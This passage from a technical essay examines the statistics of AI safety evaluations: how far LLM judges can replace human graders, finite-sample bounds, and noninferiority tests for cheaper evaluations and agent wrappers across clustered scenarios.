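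Much of this comes from trying 40 thresholds. With one attempt per task, no errors and a 10 percent budget, an exact bound for a single threshold needs 29 rejected attempts. Dividing the 5 percent by 40 raises this to 64. If the judge rejects only 30 percent of attempts, the evaluator then needs about 213 tasks, even if every rejection is correct. The simple form of Hoeffding's bound would need 335 rejected attempts, and its sharper form would need 64.

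An evaluator can avoid the correction by choosing the threshold on one set of tasks and testing only that threshold on another. Gan and colleagues split their data this way. On live websites, one attempt from each of the 68 test tasks would give about 38 rejections. If all were correct, the exact bound on the error rate would be 7.6 percent, within the 10 percent budget, but one error would raise it to 11.9 percent. Tool use and simple web tasks with weak agents would each give about 25 rejections, for a bound of 11.3 percent at best. A guarantee was therefore possible only on live websites, and only with no errors, whereas a 20 percent budget would have made one possible on all three collections.

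### Is an approximate certificate good enough?

Gan and colleagues say that TaskBoot is an approximation, not a finite-sample theorem. Like any cluster bootstrap, it gives an upper limit of zero when the data contain no errors, so it certifies an error-free threshold however few tasks the data cover. This explains the 61.9 percent on multilingual code repair, where TaskBoot certified 13 rejections from at most seven tasks. Even if those 13 were independent, the exact bound would be 20.6 percent, about twice the budget. Gan and colleagues warn that seven tasks are too few and that their simulations support TaskBoot only down to 20 tasks.

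Twenty calibration tasks can also be too few. If a judge's scores are unrelated to success, and agents always succeed on 11 percent of tasks and always fail on the rest, then 11 percent of rejections are wrong at any threshold, which is over the budget. A calibration set of 20 tasks has a 9.7 percent chance of containing none of the tasks where agents succeed. TaskBoot then certifies the threshold, though it is meant to make such mistakes at most 5 percent of the time. The simulations did not reveal this problem because they used a judge that could tell success from failure fairly well. With 29 or more tasks, the chance of drawing a calibration set with no successes would be below 5 percent.

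The simulations used 800 resamples, so the 99.875th percentile depended on the one or two highest values. Using more resamples would make the result more stable and take little extra computation.

The case for TaskBoot is practical. A team that can't certify anything may use the judge without a certificate, and TaskBoot at least measures the errors by task. Its observed error rates were well below the budget. It is best at controlling wrong rejections, which are fairly harmless because they only make an agent look worse than it is.

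In a safety evaluation, the dangerous mistake is to accept an unsafe attempt. With a 10 percent error budget, TaskBoot certified no automatic acceptances on any collection, and with a 20 percent budget it certified them only on tool use. Acceptances would be easier to certify if failures were rare, but certification would not show that the judge can detect failures. If 5 percent of items fail, even a judge that accepts everything is within a 10 percent budget, so an evaluator would instead need to limit the share of failures the judge misses.

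TaskBoot therefore seems reasonable for filtering out obvious failures when there are at least 30 tasks and a mistake wastes only some work. An evaluator should require a guaranteed bound or keep the human graders when clearing items as safe.

A more expensive judge doesn't necessarily solve the problem. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could automate 70 percent of the grading on live websites, more than the small judge, but none of it on tool use. Adjusting its scores to be more accurate probabilities wouldn't help, because TaskBoot uses only their order.

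### How much a judge can save

Sometimes an evaluator needs only the overall failure rate, not a correct grade for each item. A judge model can then grade a large sample while people grade a small part of it. The average difference between their grades on that part estimates the judge's bias, which the evaluator subtracts from the judge's failure rate on the large sample. This method is called prediction-powered inference.

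Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove a limit on how many human grades a model judge can replace. Let r be the correlation between the judge's grades and the true ones. For pass-or-fail grades on independent items, no unbiased method that treats the judge as a black box can reduce the number of human grades needed by more than a fraction r², however many items the judge grades. They also show that r² is at most one half if the judge agrees with the true grades at least 50 percent of the time but no more often than the tested model passes.

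Because the score in a safety evaluation is the share of items that pass, the judge can save more than half of the human grades only if it makes mistakes less often than the system fails. This is hard when failures are rare. Suppose a system fails on 2 percent of items, and the judge catches 80 percent of the failures and wrongly flags 2 percent of the passes. The judge agrees with the true grade on 97.6 percent of items, but the squared correlation between its grades and the true grades, r², is only 0.35, so it saves at most 35 percent of the human grades.

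Dorner and colleagues computed the limit for real models on the exam benchmark MMLU and on MT-Bench. The possible saving stayed below half, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B on MMLU. Larger savings are possible when grading is much easier than the task, as when a grader only has to check whether an email assistant forwarded a private message.

This limit is consistent with the 56 percent that TaskBoot automated on live websites, because TaskBoot allows errors in up to 10 percent of automatic decisions and isn't meant to produce an unbiased failure rate.

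Even a perfect judge can't make up for too few scenarios. When a run has no failures, a cheap judge lowers the bound only if the evaluator spends the savings on writing more scenarios.

### Correcting a failure-rate test for the judge's mistakes

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use a judge to test whether a system's failure rate is below a limit L. If the judge catches a share t of failures and wrongly flags a share f of passes, a system with a failure rate of exactly L will have a flagged rate of

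L′ = f + (t − f) × L

The evaluator estimates t and f from a small set of items that people have also graded. The system passes if the judge flags less than

L′ − 1.645 × √[L′(1 − L′)/N + L²t(1 − t)/n₁ + (1 − L)²f(1 − f)/n₀]

where N is the number of items that only the judge graded, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of failures and passes that people found. The last two terms under the root allow for the uncertainty in t and f.

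Suppose the limit is 5 percent and the judge grades 10,000 items. On the human-graded set, it catches 18 of 20 failures and wrongly flags 10 of 500 passes. L′ is then 6.4 percent, and the system passes if the judge flags less than 5.2 percent of items, which corresponds to a true failure rate of about 3.6 percent. Two thirds of the variance comes from uncertainty about false alarms, because passes are much more common than failures.

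Feng and colleagues also derive when this test is better than using the human grades alone. For a system that fails 4 percent of the time and a judge that catches 90 percent of failures, the test is better if the judge's false alarm rate is 2 percent, but worse if it is 3 percent. Even at 3 percent, prediction-powered inference could reduce the number of human grades needed by up to 48 percent, because it also uses those grades to estimate the failure rate. In their experiments, Feng and colleagues found that prediction-powered inference was usually more powerful than their test, but they accept the lower power because their test shows how good the judge is.

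Feng and colleagues claim in their abstract to control errors in finite samples, but their theorem includes a remainder that disappears only as the samples grow. One part of the remainder shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of human-graded failures, which may be very small in a safety evaluation. They acknowledge that their normal approximation may be imprecise when failures are rare, and suggest exact bounds as future work.

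The weakness is clearest when the judge makes no mistakes on the human-graded set. The last two terms are then zero, as if the judge were known to be perfect, and the system passes if the judge flags less than 4.64 percent of items. But a judge that catches 20 of 20 failures could still have a true detection rate of 86 percent. If it also had no false alarms, it would flag an average of 4.56 percent of items from a system that fails 5.3 percent of the time, and that system would usually pass.

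An exact version is possible for independent items. False alarms can only raise the flagged rate, so the failure rate is never more than the flagged rate divided by t. The evaluator can compute an exact upper limit on the flagged rate and an exact lower limit on t, each with a 2.5 percent chance of error. Dividing the first by the second gives an upper limit on the failure rate. With 20 of 20 failures caught, the lower limit on t is 83.2 percent, and the system passes if the judge flags less than about 3.8 percent of the 10,000 items. This exact test is stricter than the approximate one, especially for a judge with many false alarms.

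Shared scenarios also affect the judge's error rates, because a judge that misses one failure in a scenario will probably miss similar ones. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), which also builds the judge's error rates into its estimate, has a version that lets them differ between kinds of output, but each kind then needs its own human-graded failures. If the 20 failures came from five scenarios with four each, the exact lower limit on t would fall from 83.2 to 47.8 percent. To support a 5 percent limit, the judge's flagged rate would then have to be below 2.4 percent, even before allowing for clustering in the 10,000 items it graded.

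## Fifteen tasks and a ten-point margin

An AI agent can save work by remembering which of its earlier actions failed, but it may then avoid actions that would have succeeded. In *Stateful CARS*, Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan (2026) tested whether such an agent keeps its success rate. Their agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the older Claude Haiku 3, and dealt with retail customers in tau-bench, a benchmark that scores each task by the final state of a simulated shop's database. A wrapper around the agent recorded failed tool calls, such as those for a record that didn't exist, and blocked matching calls in later tasks. They tested for noninferiority, with a margin of 10 percentage points of success rate fixed in advance.

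Shihab and colleagues used the first 15 of the benchmark's 115 retail tasks. They ran each task in six variants of the experiment, with and without the wrapper, for a total of 90 paired runs. The wrapper did not change the average success rate. A bootstrap that resampled whole tasks gave an interval from −0.089 to +0.100 for the change, and one that treated the 90 pairs as independent gave −0.089 to +0.089. When the variants were analysed separately, four of the six failed the noninferiority test because their intervals were too wide for the margin.

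The pooled lower limit of −0.089 lies above −0.10, so the pooled result meets the margin. Shihab and colleagues still don't claim noninferiority. They point to the four failed variants and to two variants of the same Haiku configuration, one of which lost 13.3 points while the other gained 13.3. With 15 tasks, 13.3 points is a net change of two tasks. They conclude that settling the question requires a task set 10 to 100 times larger.

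### Why the pooled limit isn't enough

They are right to decline, and for stronger reasons than they give. First, a bootstrap interval from 15 clusters is too narrow. If this is a two-sided 95 percent interval, like the others in the paper, correcting the variance and using the t quantile for few clusters widens it by about 13 percent. The lower limit then falls to about −0.107, outside the margin. A one-sided 95 percent limit with the same corrections would be about −0.088, which is inside the margin. When the verdict depends on the confidence level, the evaluator needs to have chosen it beforehand.

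The margin is also too wide for Haiku, though pooling its results with Sonnet's hides this. In one variant, Haiku completed 3 of the 15 tasks without the wrapper, and the exact lower limit on that success rate is 5.7 percent. By the FDA's reasoning about margins, Haiku can be relied on for only those 5.7 points of performance. A wrapper that made it fail every task might therefore lower its success rate by less than the 10-point margin.

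The most basic problem is that there are only 15 tasks. Even if the wrapper hadn't changed a single result, the exact upper bound on the share of tasks it makes worse would be 18.1 percent, so the run couldn't have supported a 10-point margin without some assumption about how results vary between tasks.

Clustering made little difference, moving one end of the interval by about 0.011, the weight of one run out of 90. Comparing each task with itself cancels most of the difficulty that its runs share. But pairing still leaves only 15 tasks, which may not include the kinds where the wrapper does harm.

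The paper also gives exact intervals for single variants, and they show how a paired analysis can go wrong. With the wrapper, Haiku failed two tasks that it had completed without it, and completed no additional ones. The interval for the change runs from −0.13 to +0.09, so its lower end is the observed loss of 2 in 15. The method produces this limit because it treats the number of tasks on which the two agents disagree as fixed at two, and accounts only for how those two might have split. A valid limit has to allow for more than two disagreements, which could easily occur on 15 new tasks.

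### An exact test for paired results

The same kind of comparison arises when an evaluator wants to replace a full safety evaluation with a cheaper one and runs both on the same items. For each item there are four possibilities. Both evaluations catch a failure, neither does, only the full one does, or only the cheaper one does. Call the probabilities of the last two a and g. The full evaluation's detection rate is the probability that both catch a failure plus a, and the cheaper one's is the same probability plus g. Subtracting gives

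loss = a − g

Items on which the two agree drop out. An evaluator can therefore bound the loss by bounding a from above and g from below. Suppose that out of n independent items, only the full evaluation catches a failure on x and only the cheaper one does on y. Then

U = (exact upper limit for x in n) − (exact lower limit for y in n)

Each limit has an error probability of at most 2.5 percent, so the probability that either is wrong is at most 5 percent. Adding the error probabilities is valid even though the two counts are related, since an item can't fall into both groups. If both limits are correct, a is at most the first and g is at least the second, so the loss is at most U. The cheaper evaluation is noninferior if U is below the margin.

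Haiku lost two of the 15 tasks. This method puts the upper limit on the loss at 40.5 points, while the earlier interval put it at 13.

Ivry (2026) uses this bound in *Task-Aware Answer Preservation Under Audio Compression for Large Audio Language Models* to decide whether an audio model still answers questions correctly when its recordings are compressed. Several questions about one recording would form a cluster, so Ivry draws one question at random from each recording. Ivry uses a fifth of the recordings to choose the compression settings and the rest to test them. The tolerance is 5 percentage points of additional error. Ivry plans three claims per experiment, so each claim gets a third of the 5 percent significance level, and each binomial limit gets half of that.

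The same pair of limits, with the roles reversed, gives a lower limit on the loss. There are then three possible results. If the upper limit is within the tolerance, the setting passes. If the lower limit is above it, the setting fails. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, and Ivry withholds approval. On 5,580 recordings, all three occurred with the model Qwen2-Audio:

- At a compressed rate of 3 kilobits per second, error rose by 2.63 points overall, with limits of 1.50 and 3.77, so this setting passed the overall check.
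- At the same rate, error on questions about sounds rose by 4.98 points, with limits of 3.02 and 6.91. That result was inconclusive.
- When a different method kept about four fifths of each recording, error on questions about speech rose by 8.59 points. The lower limit was 6.03, so that setting failed for speech.

None of the compressed settings Ivry selected passed for every question type. The inconclusive category is useful in safety evaluations too, because it separates a cheaper method that has been shown to miss too much from one that hasn't been tested enough to judge.

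Subtracting the lower limit for y gives the cheaper evaluation credit for failures that only it catches, but it requires splitting the 5 percent error probability between two limits. Suppose 200 independent items include 8 failures that only the full evaluation catches and 3 that only the cheaper one catches. The limits are 7.73 and 0.31 percent, so U is 7.4 points. If the evaluator gives no credit and uses the whole 5 percent for the limit on the 8 misses, that limit is 7.1 points. Credit helps only when the cheaper method catches many failures that the full one misses. In a safety evaluation, some of those extra catches may be false alarms, which shouldn't offset missed failures. Giving no credit is therefore the better default, and the evaluator has to choose before seeing the results.

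### Counting scenarios with a missed failure

For items that share scenarios, the evaluator can count scenarios instead. Mark a scenario as missed if it has at least one item on which the full evaluation catches a failure and the cheaper one doesn't. The earlier argument for counting failed scenarios carries over, since extra catches by the cheaper method can only reduce the net loss. With scenarios weighted equally, this gives

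loss in detection rate ≤ share of scenarios missed

The exact bound on the share of missed scenarios is therefore also a bound on the loss.

The margin alone therefore sets the smallest possible number of scenarios. The earlier table of minimum scenario counts gives 29 scenarios for a 10-point margin and 59 for a 5-point margin if the cheaper evaluation misses nothing. An evaluator who reserves half of the error probability for crediting extra catches needs 36 and 72 scenarios, respectively.

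An effective sample size cannot replace this count. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) constructs two populations of tasks, each attempted repeatedly, with the same average success rate of 10 percent and the same correlation of 0.1 between attempts. In the first population, the chance that a task never succeeds falls to zero as attempts accumulate, while in the second, 47 percent of tasks never succeed. The effective sample size is the same for both and implies that 35 percent of tasks never succeed, which is wrong for both. If a "success" is a missed failure, an evaluator who sees no misses could be dealing with either population.

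The count of missed scenarios also requires both evaluations to use the same transcripts, or the cheaper one to use a subset of them. If the cheaper evaluation runs the tested system again, some misses will be due to chance. If a scenario has ten items that each fail independently 10 percent of the time, a full run finds at least one failure there 65 percent of the time. When it does, a second full run would still find none 35 percent of the time, so the full evaluation could fail a noninferiority test against itself. Running the full evaluation twice shows how large this effect is.

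### Detecting known failures

When failures are rare, a program that marks everything as a pass can meet a margin on the loss over all scenarios, as described earlier. Bounding the proportion of known failures that the cheaper method catches avoids this weakness, but it uses only the scenarios in which the full evaluation found a failure. Given the number of these scenarios, they are independent draws from the failing scenarios in the population, so the exact bound applies with that number as the sample size.

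The requirement of 29 or 59 then applies to failing scenarios. If a tenth of scenarios fail, an evaluator needs about 290 scenarios to expect 29 failing ones, and somewhat more to be reasonably sure of getting 29. Planting faults avoids the need for these extra scenarios.

### A decision about an AI grader

Suppose a developer tests an email assistant on 80 scenarios with 10 items each. People have graded all 800 transcripts, and the developer wants an AI grader to grade future ones. The developer decides beforehand that the AI grader may miss a known failure in at most 10 percent of failing scenarios, and sets a separate limit on false alarms.

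People find 96 failed items, spread over 32 scenarios. The AI grader catches 94 of them, and the two that it misses are in the same scenario. There are three ways to turn this into an upper bound:

| Unit counted | Missed | Upper bound (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Failed items, treated as independent | 2 of 96 | 6.4 |
| All scenarios | 1 of 80 | 5.8 |
| Scenarios with a known failure | 1 of 32 | 14.0 |

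The first bound is invalid because both misses came from one scenario. The second is valid for the loss over all scenarios, but that isn't the claim the developer planned to make. The third matches the planned claim, but at 14.0 percent it exceeds the ten-point margin. The developer therefore can't call the AI grader noninferior and should keep the human graders for now.

The study was too small to allow any misses, and the AI grader missed one failing scenario in 32. The result therefore isn't evidence that the grader is bad. With no misses in 32 failing scenarios, the bound would have been 8.9 percent. With one miss, the developer needed 46 failing scenarios, or about 115 scenarios at the observed failure share of 40 percent. The developer would need to run a new study of that size, because extending this one after seeing its result would invalidate the bound.

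The developer should also read the two missed transcripts. The next study may not need such a strict margin if the AI grader overlooked a harmless formality, but no average will be reassuring if it overlooked a leaked password.

### A large-sample test for clustered data

The count treats a scenario with one missed failure as if everything in it had been missed. Hong, Lim and Bae (2026), in *Beyond Point Estimates*, describe a test that uses the size of the difference in each cluster. It compares a candidate with a reference method on the same clustered data. If d is the candidate's score minus the reference's, SE is the clustered standard error of that difference and Δ is the margin, the candidate is noninferior when

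(d + Δ)/SE > 1.645

This standard error also accounts for the correlation between the two methods' scores. The test works for accuracy, the share of failures caught, and more complicated scores such as F1, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of flagged items that are failures.

Hong and colleagues checked their intervals on 2,000 simulated datasets per setting, with 100 to 300 items in each cluster and strong dependence. The table shows how often nominal 95 percent intervals contained the true value across several scores. The last column covers settings where all items in a cluster are equally correlated.

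| Clusters | Clustered intervals (percent) | Intervals that ignore clusters (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 91.2 to 94.7 | 18.4 to 43.5 |
| 100 | 93.1 to 95.3 | 19.6 to 43.2 |
| 200 | 93.7 to 95.5 | 19.2 to 44.8 |

More clusters bring the coverage of the clustered intervals closer to 95 percent but do not improve that of the others. When only neighbouring items were strongly correlated, ignoring clusters reduced coverage less, to between 74 and 93 percent.

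Hong and colleagues also give a formula for the number of items needed. For a true difference d₁ and a desired power it is

N = (1.645 + z)² × V/(d₁ + Δ)²

where z is 0.84 for 80 percent power and 1.28 for 90 percent, and V is the variance of the difference multiplied by the number of items, estimated from pilot data. In a simulation with a margin of 1 point on F1 and 100 items per cluster, the formula called for 72 clusters for 80 percent power and 100 clusters for 90 percent. The test then succeeded in 80.2 and 91.4 percent of trials.

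Counting missed clusters would require 299 clusters for a 1-point margin, even with no misses. The large-sample test needs only 72, partly because differences averaged over 100 items are small and similar from cluster to cluster, and partly because the candidate in this simulation was about 0.7 points better than the reference. If the two had been equally good, the formula would have given nearly three times as many clusters.

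In one Sonnet variant, the agents with and without the wrapper disagreed on 5 of the 15 tasks. If a third of tasks typically produce a disagreement and the wrapper truly makes no difference, the formula shows that Shihab and colleagues would have needed just over 200 tasks, run once each, for 80 percent power with a 10-point margin. That fits their estimate of at least ten times as many tasks, and it is more than the 115 in the retail set. The average over all six variants is less noisy, so about 30 tasks with six runs each would be enough, even at the stricter 2.5 percent error level that a two-sided interval implies, if the normal approximation holds with so few tasks. But the average is less useful, because a developer uses one model at a time.

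Pilot data can mislead when they contain few clusters. Hong and colleagues use phone sensor data from 30 people to test whether a small model for recognising activities such as walking and sitting is noninferior to a larger one. A pilot with three people suggested that the small model would lose 1.5 points of F1. On the 25 people kept for the final test, it lost 7.2 points, twice the margin of 3.6. They describe the example as an illustration of their method and say that they chose the margin to suit the size of the dataset.

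Hong and colleagues separately tested, on the same 25 people, whether the small model beat a fixed benchmark score. The p-value was 0.181 when the test accounted for clustering and below 0.001 when it did not, so ignoring the clusters would have made a non-significant result appear significant.

Hong and colleagues warn that the approximation may fail with few clusters, and they know of no general exact method for scores of this kind. In the AI grader example, suppose the grader misses every failure in 10 percent of failing scenarios, exactly the margin, and none in the rest. With 32 failing scenarios and one missed scenario, the large-sample upper limit on the loss is 8.2 percent, so the grader passes. With no missed scenarios, the standard error is zero, so the test is either undefined or passed automatically. Zero or one missed scenario occurs 15.6 percent of the time, three times the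 intended error rate. Under the exact count, the grader passes only with no missed scenarios, which happens 3.4 percent of the time.

The large-sample test therefore suits comparisons with at least about 50 clusters and differences in many of them, such as a comparison of two graders that each disagree with people in most scenarios. The exact count is safer when nearly all scenarios show no difference.

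### How much of a benchmark is enough?

Running only part of an evaluation can also reduce its cost. Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, used completed public results to find when part of a benchmark supports the same conclusion as the whole. For each pair of AI agents, the question was whether one beats the other by more than a chosen threshold. Huang replayed the results in at least 500 random orders per comparison, stopped at different points, and compared the partial conclusion with the final one.

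At each stopping point a bootstrap of the tasks seen so far decided the comparison. If more than 5 percent of the resamples disagreed with the observed result, the comparison stayed unresolved. It also stayed unresolved if the run hadn't covered each group of tasks roughly in proportion to its size. The groups were code repositories in SWE-bench, types of customer service in tau-bench, and difficulty levels within each part of AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps. Huang called a partial run sufficient if it met all of these targets:

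- At most 5 percent wrong conclusions in each direction
- At most 5 percent of comparisons decided without proper coverage
- At most 25 percent of comparisons unresolved

The table shows the smallest sufficient share of tasks, in steps of 5 percentage points.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Any lead | Lead above 5 points | Lead above 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 585 | 15 percent | 15 percent | 15 percent |
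| tau-bench | 278 | 25 percent | 30 percent | 35 percent |
| SWE-bench Verified | about 496 | 90 percent | 90 percent | 90 percent |
| SWE-bench Lite | about 300 | More than 95 percent | 55 percent | 35 percent |

Determining which agent is ahead, the simplest question, requires about 88 tasks on AppWorld, 70 on tau-bench and 447 on SWE-bench Verified. On SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of software repairs, even 285 tasks weren't enough.

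The main obstacle was unresolved comparisons, rather than wrong conclusions. With a quarter of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, errors and coverage were within their targets, but 94 percent of comparisons were unresolved. Reporting only the error rate would have made that partial run look excellent. On SWE-bench Lite, 27 percent of comparisons were still unresolved after 95 percent of the tasks.

The required share of tasks depends on the benchmark, the decision and the coverage rule. Raising the threshold to 10 points made the decision much easier on SWE-bench Lite, because a difference of one or two tasks no longer determined the outcome, but slightly harder on tau-bench. When Huang relaxed the coverage rule to let each repository in SWE-bench Lite be one task short, 75 percent of the tasks became enough to answer the simplest question.

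The bootstrap probably causes part of the difficulty on SWE-bench Lite, because it treats the observed tasks as a sample from an endless supply even when the benchmark is nearly finished. Suppose agent A leads agent B by 10 tasks after 285 of 300, and the two have disagreed on 60. About one resample in ten shows A level or behind, so the comparison stays unresolved. Yet B would have to win at least 10 more of the last 15 tasks than A to catch up. Huang also tried a bound that accounts for the fixed number of tasks, but it was even more cautious and was sufficient only for AppWorld at 75 percent.

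The order of the tasks can matter more than their number. On tau-bench, running the cheapest quarter of the tasks first used only 11.5 percent of the cost. That subset never covered the groups properly, and forced decisions based on it missed 4 of the 5 leads above 5 points and both leads above 10 points. Shihab and colleagues took the first 15 retail tasks, about 13 percent of the retail set. A random or stratified draw would have cost the same and been more representative.

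Huang limits these results to the completed records, so the results don't show that 15 percent of AppWorld will be enough for future agents. The 153 AppWorld pairs come from only 18 agents, and pairs that share an agent aren't independent. At most nine pairs can be chosen without using any agent twice. If a partial run had judged all nine correctly, the exact upper bound on the share of pairs it misjudges would be 28 percent.
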